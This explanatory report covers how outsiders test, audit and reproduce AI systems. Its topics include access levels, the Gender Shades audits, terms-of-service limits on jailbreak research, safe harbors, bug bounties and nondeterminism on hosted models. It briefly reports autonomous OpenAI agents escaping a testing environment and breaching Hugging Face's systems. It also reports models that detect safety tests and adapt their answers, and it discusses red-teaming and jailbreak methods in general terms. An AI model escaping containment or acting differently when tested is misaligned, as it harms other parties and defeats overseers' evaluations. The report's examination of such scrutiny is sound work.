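# Who can test, audit and reproduce an AI system: how access levels shape outside scrutiny

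## What are the access levels, and what do testing, auditing and reproduction each need?

Outside scrutiny of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer, such as academic researchers, journalists, and staff at government institutes and specialised firms. They may want to know how a chatbot answers medical questions, whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or whether a developer's published safety results are correct. They depend on the developer, which decides who may use the system, how much of it they may see and, often, what they may publish. These are separate decisions, and treating them as one causes much confusion about "open" and "closed" AI.

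### The parts of a system and the ways of releasing it

The core of an AI system is a model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides the model into datasets, code and weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. They determine how the model turns an input into an output. The code includes the programs that train and run the model. The datasets include the material the model learned from and the material its developer tested it on.

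To turn a model into a chatbot, a company adds an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters that screen inputs and outputs, and logs of what users do. Users interact with the combined system, so if the chatbot refuses to answer, they usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

A release mode determines who may use a system and on what terms. In a *public* release, such as ChatGPT, anyone may use the system, free or for a fee, through a website or an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a model running on the provider's computers). Users see the finished product's behaviour but none of its components, although some APIs let customers write their own system prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples).

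*Early access* comes before general release and goes to people on a waitlist, chosen partners or invited testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK government's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Early users may get the coming product or a version without its safeguards, depending on the terms of the invitation.

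In a *business-only* release, the developer sells to organisations under contract. A typical example is software that ranks job applicants, which the employer can log in to but the applicants cannot. The customer sees outputs and often has the logs and prompts from its own installation, but it does not have the weights or the training data.

The remaining mode is *publication* of code, weights or data for anyone to download. Meta published the weights of its language model Llama 3.1 405B this way. Most models called open source are really "open-weight", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because their developers withhold the training code and datasets. Publication also differs from a public release in what it exposes, because the downloader gets the model, usually without the system prompt, filters and logs of the developer's own product.

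The habit of grading releases, instead of calling them open or closed, goes back to Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen
- staged, as when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied possible harms along the way
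- hosted, through a web page or chat window, as with ChatGPT
- API access, as with the original GPT-3
- downloadable, where the developer hands over the model but withholds something else, such as the training data
- fully open, as with BLOOM, a language model that a community of over 1,000 researchers built.

Towards the open end of the gradient, outsiders can study and audit more, but the developer has less control over misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a similar spectrum, with a separate step for fine-tuning through an API. A single spectrum can't easily represent every release decision, because staged release is about timing and hosting is about the interface. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of whom to let in, as a further decision on top of hosted, API or downloadable access, so a system sold only to hospitals has no level of its own. The gradient is therefore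 much more useful for comparing what developers release than for comparing who receives it.

### How deep an outsider can look

Access depth is how much of a system an outsider can see or change. The usual terms for it come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added a category, outside-the-box access.

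With *black-box* access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The tester can run a fixed set of questions, write attacks by hand, or use a program to vary a prompt until the safeguards fail, but cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

*Grey-box* access adds some inside information, such as output probabilities, hidden reasoning or a version without safeguards. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty. A tester who sees only replies must ask repeatedly to discover this, but the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can reveal it much sooner. A version without safeguards helps testers determine whether a model is unable to do something or is declining to do it.

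*White-box* access covers a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. A tester can calculate which small change to an input would most alter the output, search the model's internals for the mechanism behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has a hidden harmful ability. The tester doesn't strictly need a copy of the weights for any of this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

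*Outside-the-box* access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results and staff. It is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box access. Someone with the training records but no way to query the model could check a claim about the data but could not test the model. Someone who downloads open weights has the whole model but may know very little about how the developer made it. How much each kind of access improves an audit is an empirical question.

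Writers disagree on where the boundaries between access levels lie. Charnock and colleagues count both raw reasoning and a safeguard-free version as black-box access, since neither exposes the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and system prompt that a business holds when it deploys another company's model. Testers in two evaluations labelled "grey-box" may therefore have had quite different material, so a reader should look for the list of what they had.

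The depth of access to an AI system is separate from its release mode, which affects how many people get access. A public chatbot offers broad but shallow access, because millions of people can test it but only from the outside. A private inspection at a company's offices offers narrow access that can be deep. Published weights offer access that is both broad and deep, at least to the model itself, while access to a business-only tool is often neither. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a similar choice for AI auditing as a whole, between a few embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's) and a large body of auditors with more independence and less access.

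### Means, time and permission

Even when only a few outsiders get access, they may not see much. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. What outsiders can examine and publish therefore also depends on how long their access lasts and who controls the report.

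Outsiders also need the means to use the access they are given. In *Beyond Release*, a follow-up to the release gradient, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that a component can be available without being accessible. They divide accessibility into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill to use them) and utility (such as whether the system handles the user's language and is adequately documented).

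Llama 3.1 405B shows how much a researcher's resources can affect access. The model has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes at one byte each and 810 gigabytes at the original precision of two bytes. An Nvidia H100, the chip that the paper uses for its estimate, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that the one-byte version needs at least eight of these chips, or $200,000, and that the original version needs twelve to handle the longest inputs, or $300,000, excluding servers. An outside company would run the model for its customers at $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $16 per million of output. A researcher without a large grant therefore tends to query an "open" model through a company's API, which gives black-box access or slightly more. Renting chips avoids the purchase price, and smaller models run on a personal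 computer. Hardware is the biggest obstacle for long projects and for fine-tuning, which takes 3.25 terabytes of memory for this model.

Time limits what a tester can do even with good access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. The researchers argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. However, longer periods can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version tested differs from the one released.

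Restrictions on publication are the limit that readers of a finished report are least likely to notice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits called "external" even though the developer had chosen and paid the assessor, set the scope and sometimes kept a veto over negative results. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Both had promised evaluators editorial freedom only weeks before. Under such terms, the public may learn little of what an evaluator with deep access finds.

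### Testing, audit and reproduction

*External testing* means experiments on a system's behaviour by people who do not work for its developer. It needs a working system and enough queries to tell a pattern from chance, but it does not need a standard to judge the results against. If a doctor finds that a chatbot gives wrong dosages, that finding is useful even if no rule says how often a chatbot may be wrong.

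An *audit* is an independent check of a system, or of its developer's claims and practices, against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit may involve either or both. If a company claims that it keeps its weights secure, or that its safety team can stop a release, an auditor can't verify the claim by prompting the model and has to see records and talk to staff.

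Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

*Reproduction* means obtaining a reported result again. An outsider can *rerun* a test by sending the same inputs to the same version of the model with the same settings, or *rebuild* the system by training it again, using either the original code and data or a description of them. Other sciences make a related distinction. The US National Academies, in *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the original data and code, and "replicability"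 for getting them from newly collected data. In machine learning, "replicability" can also mean that a different team writes its own code, as *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) explains.

How much an outsider can repeat depends on what the original researchers share. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) adopts a four-part scale: a written description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. More sharing makes a matching result more likely, but that result can still be wrong, because running the same code on the same data repeats any mistakes in them. Reproducing a finding from the description alone is harder and fails more often, but success is better evidence that the finding holds generally.

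They also distinguish a repeat that gives the same outcome from one that only supports the same interpretation. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 90 of 100 dangerous requests, and a rerun finds 88 refusals. The outcome is slightly different, which is normal for models whose answers vary from run to run, but it supports the same interpretation.

The table shows what people with access can do under each release mode, assuming they have no further agreement with the developer. In the audit column, no mode is marked "possible" without qualification, because none opens a company's internal records or requires its staff to answer questions.

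| Release mode | External testing | Audit | Reproduction by rerunning | Reproduction by rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Possible: anyone can send inputs and read outputs | Partly possible: covers claims about behaviour, not about training or company practice | Partly possible: works only while the provider keeps the same version running | Impossible: the developer keeps the weights, training code and data |
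| Early access | Partly possible: invited users only, often for a short time | Partly possible: the developer's terms set the depth and may restrict publication | Partly possible: access ends, and the released version may differ | Impossible: the developer keeps the training code and data |
| Business-only | Partly possible: customers can test, but the people affected cannot | Partly possible: customers may hold logs and prompts, but not training records | Partly possible: customers only, and only on an unchanged version | Impossible: the developer keeps the weights, training code and data |
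| Published weights only | Possible: testers can also inspect and modify the model, given the hardware | Partly possible: the model is open, but the company's records are not | Possible: a downloaded copy does not change | Impossible: the training code and data are missing |
| Published weights, code and data | Possible: testers can also trace faults back to the training data | Partly possible: the method is open too, but company practice is not | Possible: a downloaded copy does not change | Possible: needs enough computing power for a full training run, and results may differ slightly |

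## What can outsiders find out by testing a publicly available system?

Anyone with an account can ask a public chatbot questions and post the worst answer online. Finding out how often it gives bad answers takes more planning, and the result depends on assumptions that are hard to check from outside.

### From a claim to a failure rate

Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of common medicines. She might work like this:

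1. Choose a claim that a test could prove wrong. "The chatbot is safe for patients" is too vague. "The chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose on the label" will do, because anyone can look up the label.
2. Sample the inputs. She lists the medicines, ages and ways of asking that matter, then draws questions from the list at random, so that she doesn't favour the ones she expects to go wrong.
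3. Run them. Each question goes into a new conversation. She saves the whole reply with the date, the settings and the model's name, since the provider may change the model before she finishes.
4. Grade the replies by a rule written in advance. A second pharmacist can grade some of them separately, to show how often two experts agree. With thousands of replies, testers often hand the grading to another language model, and then they have to measure that model's mistakes too.
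5. Estimate the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, with a margin for chance.

If 30 of 3,000 replies recommend too much, the estimated rate is 1%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

A clean result is easier to misread. Suppose none of the 3,000 replies fails. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence:

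p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If a system fails more than 0.1% of the time, 3,000 independent tests will all pass less than one time in twenty. But a failure rate of 0.1% still means 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. A popular chatbot reaches that many uses quickly. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users when Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

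Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a rough upper limit on the rate. With 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%, and the pharmacist would need about 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the tester asks 300 questions ten times each, she has 3,000 replies, but a chatbot that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. In the worst case, she learns only as much as she would from 300 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.1%. If the grader misses half of the dangerous replies, the limit doubles. If it wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it will report about 30 false failures.

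The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real use, but they often don't. Researchers can see public posts on social media, but as Longpre and colleagues point out, a chatbot's outputs are not publicly visible, so the pharmacist has to guess how patients phrase their questions. Her single questions leave out long conversations, photographs of pill packets, languages she doesn't speak, and patients who argue with the answer. Some models may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a Decoder headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

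Random sampling is an even poorer guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps trying. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once.

A tester can refute a claim that a system never does something by finding one counterexample, without measuring how often it happens. Much of the outside work on AI safety involves looking for counterexamples. Researchers call this red teaming, which means acting as an adversary and trying to make the system misbehave. Longpre and colleagues list discoveries that include weaknesses in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the provider's own API, both made by outsiders after release. However, a list of successful attacks cannot show how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

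### What public tests have changed

The best-known outside test of a commercial AI product is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) all sold software that classified a face in a photograph as male or female. None of them reported results on an existing public benchmark (a standard set of test items). *Gender Shades* ran the same photographs through all three APIs. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so she was not an outsider to Microsoft, but the test needed only the commercial interfaces.

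The choice of photographs was the important step because about 80% and 86% of the people in the two existing benchmarks the researchers examined had lighter skin. A product could therefore score well overall while failing on darker faces. The researchers built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified.

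| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could have shifted IBM's 34.7% error rate by roughly six points either way, far too little to explain the gap. Picture quality was a more serious concern because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these had comparable resolution and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Among these portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups.

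The portraits were also easier to analyze than everyday pictures because they had steady poses and neutral or smiling faces, so the researchers expected higher error rates in real use. A test that differs from real use can still be informative if the tester knows whether the difference makes the results look better or worse.

The researchers could not find the cause. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, a small piece of grey-box information, which was lowest for darker-skinned women. No company disclosed its training data, so the suggestion that it contained too few faces of darker-skinned women remained a guess.

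*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named, and they misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This is probably good evidence that public naming works, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

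The companies could also have tuned their products to those 1,270 portraits. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used different pictures, 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities. On the male-or-female task, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which by then had also released a new version after a public audit. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had tested. The improvement therefore carried over to new faces, but not to estimating age, where the gaps were about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

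The researchers suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only what outsiders publicly test. This seems plausible, but the age result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on just 20 people per group and because Clarifai, which had faced no such pressure, had a smaller age gap of 11 points.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) more recently applied the same approach to chatbots. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Because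 the broadcasters used a common set of questions, the answers are not fully independent, and the margin of error is wider than it would be for 3,000 independent tests. Only an enormous margin would change the conclusion that significant problems are common. The result applies only to questions about the news. The broadcasters needed no permission or inside information from the four companies to run the test.

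### What gets in a tester's way

A modest test costs little money. At the prices that Solaiman and colleagues gave for running Llama 3.1 405B through an outside company, a 500-token question and a 1,000-token answer together cost just under two cents. The pharmacist's 3,000 tests would cost $55.50. The 3 million tests that could bring the limit down to one in a million would cost $55,500, and grading the answers at two minutes each would take a person 100,000 hours.

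Large tests practically require an API, which lets a program send the requests automatically. But the consumer product may behave differently. It has its own system prompt and filters, and often web search and memory of earlier conversations, so the doses the pharmacist gets through the API may be better or worse than the ones her patients see. Testing the consumer version avoids this problem but is slow and hard to automate.

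Hidden reasoning limits how well outside testers can explain a model's errors. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but a provider may show users only a summary of those steps or nothing, partly to make the model harder for rivals to copy. A pharmacist testing such a model can see that a dose is wrong, but not whether the model misread the patient's age or used the wrong maximum dose.

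To open an account, a user must accept terms of service, including a usage policy that lists what the user may not do. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024 and found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the methods that safety researchers use, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). A pharmacist who asks a chatbot ordinary questions would break no such rule, but someone testing whether it would help to poison a person would have to ask it to, which the policy forbids. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, gives the example of researchers assessing threats to US national security, who may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

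A company can enforce its terms by closing a tester's account or by suing. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so the most. Their one detailed case is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

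Only three of the seven companies had a visible process for appealing against enforcement. Losing an account can also end a researcher's other projects on the same model, which may deter researchers more than the small risk of a lawsuit.

How much research this has prevented is unknown. The paper's account of a chilling effect comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone who gave up on the idea. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But they report that researchers chose milder attacks to study, held back findings or shared them only with friends, and that much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers can run Llama 2 on their own computers, where they don't risk losing an account. If this pattern is general, outsiders know most about certain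 systems partly because those are the safest to test, and other systems may need testing more.

### Why companies restrict testing

Companies restrict some outside testing mainly because they can't always tell research from misuse. A request for help in making a pathogen more infectious reads the same whether it comes from a safety researcher or from someone who wants the pathogen. If a company allowed such requests whenever the user claimed to be a researcher, it would have no safeguard left. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* suggests that even real credentials don't settle the question. Publishing a jailbreak in a paper adds another risk, because any reader can use it until the company fixes it.

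Companies have also tried to meet the demand for research through researcher access programmes, which offer approved applicants free or subsidised use of a model and sometimes deeper access than the public gets. Longpre and colleagues call these programmes laudable but inadequate. Some applicants never hear back, possibly because few staff handle many applications, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. A company that chooses its own testers can also exclude its critics, intentionally or not. If a programme provides credits but leaves the usage policy in force, researchers can afford more tests but are still not allowed to run those the policy forbids.

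### Safe harbors and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues propose an alternative that depends on how testers behave rather than who they are. They want companies to offer two safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who follow certain rules.

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers for good-faith work. Researchers worry about two US laws in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. They have some reason to worry, because when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued in its defence that the newspaper's probing of the model amounted to hacking. The company would treat good-faith research as authorised and waive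 any conflicting terms of service. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), respect users' privacy and avoid harm to real systems. The company would not have the final say on who had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves in their existing policies.

Such a promise covers civil lawsuits by the company that makes it, but not criminal prosecution. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

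The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. In one version, a university or non-profit organisation vets researchers in advance, gives them access under its own API keys and takes responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data. In the other version, an independent and transparent appeals process restores wrongly suspended accounts.

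The legal promise is of little use to someone who wants to misuse the system, because it lapses when they break the rules. Protecting accounts is harder. Approving researchers in advance brings back the problem of selection, since the company still decides which universities to trust, while an appeals process leaves researchers locked out until someone rules on their case. The choice seems to depend on the kind of test. Appeals are probably enough for tests of bias or false medical advice, where a few bad answers do little damage. In tests involving pathogens, few companies are likely to leave an account running without knowing who is using it.

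Researchers also asked the US government for legal protection. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201, and in 2024 it ruled on a proposed exemption for "trustworthiness" research into biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs of generative AI. According to the Federal Register (2024), opponents called the proposal premature and so broad that it might cover Blu-ray players. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. It thought that Section 1201 did not apply to most of the research, but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also accepted academics' statements that the law was discouraging them.

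The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Register reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. This is hard to fault as an account of the practical problem, since a company could still have closed the account of a researcher who had an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official saying the decision was not a comment on the policy behind the research. The decision left open whether using a jailbreak prompt can violate copyright law. The existing exemption for good-faith security research continues.

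A tester who finds a flaw also needs a way to report it. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), compare AI with software security, where researchers have long had established ways to report bugs. They propose agreed rules of conduct for testers and a standard report form with enough detail for the company to reproduce the flaw. They want companies to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer testers a legal safe harbor and rewards modelled on the "bug bounties" of software security. They also propose a shared system for passing reports on, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher reports a jailbreak only to OpenAI, Google's users may remain exposed, but publishing it would also inform attackers.

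### What companies have changed

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had kept the promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. OpenAI was the first company to act. After seeing a draft of the safe harbor paper, it extended its promise of legal protection beyond conventional security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the scope of the new wording ambiguous.

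Some companies have since paid outsiders to attack their models. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that could get past its biology safeguards. OpenAI vetted the applicants and bound them to confidentiality, so the public learns what they found only if OpenAI discloses it. These bounties permit tests that the usage policy otherwise forbids, but only for people the company selects and on a subject it chooses.

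In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI testing that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne defines a safe harbor as protecting researchers only from legal action by the organisation that issues it, so the standard's value depends on which AI developers adopt it. A safe harbor does not bind prosecutors, but the US Justice Department has said since 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to charges. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had pressed the department to explain how this policy applies to AI.

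Account penalties have softened for at least one tool, though not because of a research case. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google changed the terms of its coding tool Antigravity after an outcry over a developer's suspended Google account. Users who break the tool's rules now lose access to the tool but not to their whole Google account. Testers therefore no longer risk losing years of email, but they can still lose access to the system they are testing.

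## Why is it hard to repeat a test on a hosted model?

Suppose the pharmacist keeps her account and runs her 3,000 questions again six months later. Now 2% of the replies recommend too high a dose, up from 1%. The chatbot may have become more dangerous, but she can't be sure she tested the same chatbot twice.

A tester who asks a hosted model the same questions twice can get different results for four reasons. The provider may have updated the model or its system prompt without telling her. It may have retired the version she tested and moved her to a newer one. The model generates its words partly at random. And the provider's computers can return different replies to the same question even when she turns that randomness off.

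### Updates and retirements

Users usually can't see when a hosted model is updated. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider could make to save money, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision, cutting off the start of a long conversation, shortening the hidden reasoning, or reusing an answer to a similar question. A user who reads the replies is unlikely to notice if this happens only occasionally. The list isn't evidence that any particular provider does these things. Providers also have good reasons to change a system. If the pharmacist reported the dangerous doses and the company fixed them, nobody could repeat her original result.

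The retirement of a hosted model is easier to notice. Codex was an OpenAI model for writing computer code (OpenAI has since reused the name for a coding tool). On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model that Thursday, which gave researchers three days to finish any work that depended on it. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, put the number of academic papers that had used Codex at about a hundred, though it also warned that "hundreds" would no longer be reproducible.

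When OpenAI decided to discontinue its Codex code model, it advised users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was supposed to be better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. But researchers can't check a result about Codex by testing a different model, even a better one. After criticism, OpenAI kept Codex available through its researcher access programme for a limited time, without saying how long.

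Notice periods have since become longer. OpenAI publishes a list of shutdown dates for the models in its API. Anthropic's policy at the start of 2026 promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of such models for at least as long as the company exists. Sixty days is probably enough to move software to another model, but peer review often takes longer, so a company can still retire a model before a paper that tested it is published. Someone could run the model again from the saved weights, but the promise does not give outsiders a right to query it.

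### Random sampling and shared hardware

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one of them at random. Many APIs let the user control how random the draw is through a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

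Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published in September 2025, shows that a hosted model's answers to the same prompt vary because of the way the server handles many users at once. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but this is mostly wrong. Running the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

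Computers round most of a model's numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, the server processes requests from different users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The reply a user receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though nothing from their conversations enters hers.

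The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice. Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

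The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of the new software took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, about 60% longer than the 26 seconds the ordinary software took. The code was not well optimised, so the slowdown could probably be reduced. A provider could run a slower, repeatable service for testers without changing its main product. Even then, different hardware or a new version of the software could change the replies.

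This noise is a modest problem for the pharmacist's failure rate. Across 3,000 questions, some replies will change from safe to dangerous and others from dangerous to safe, and the margin of error accounts for most of the difference. Noise is a bigger problem when the evidence is a single reply. If she reports one lethal recommendation, the company may send the same question and get a correct answer, even if both are telling the truth.

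### Telling a change from chance

Suppose a model answers 84% of a set of questions correctly in March and 76% in June. Whether the drop means anything depends on the number of questions. If both runs have n questions and the results are independent, the usual test statistic is the difference divided by the standard error that chance would produce. The average of the two scores is 80%, so

z = (0.84 − 0.76) / √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / n)

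Researchers conventionally treat a z value above about 1.96 as evidence of a real difference. With 100 questions, z is about 1.4, and an unchanged model would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. With 1,000 questions, z is about 4.5, and an unchanged model would show such a gap less than once in 100,000 attempts.

A tester who sends the same questions both times can often learn more by comparing the answers one by one. The eight-point drop on 100 questions could have come from eight answers that went from right to wrong while the rest stayed the same. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time, so even this small test would suggest that something changed. But if 20 answers got worse and 12 got better, z is again about 1.4. She needs the individual answers from March for this comparison,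 not just the score. Running the test twice on the same day also helps, because it shows how many answers change between runs anyway.

Even a very high z only shows that the two sets of results differ by more than chance. She can't tell from it what the provider changed, or whether the model became less capable.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, there was an argument over whether ChatGPT was getting worse, as many users thought. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. In one test, the models had to say whether a number was prime or composite (divisible by something other than 1 and itself). The first version of the paper used only prime numbers and reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

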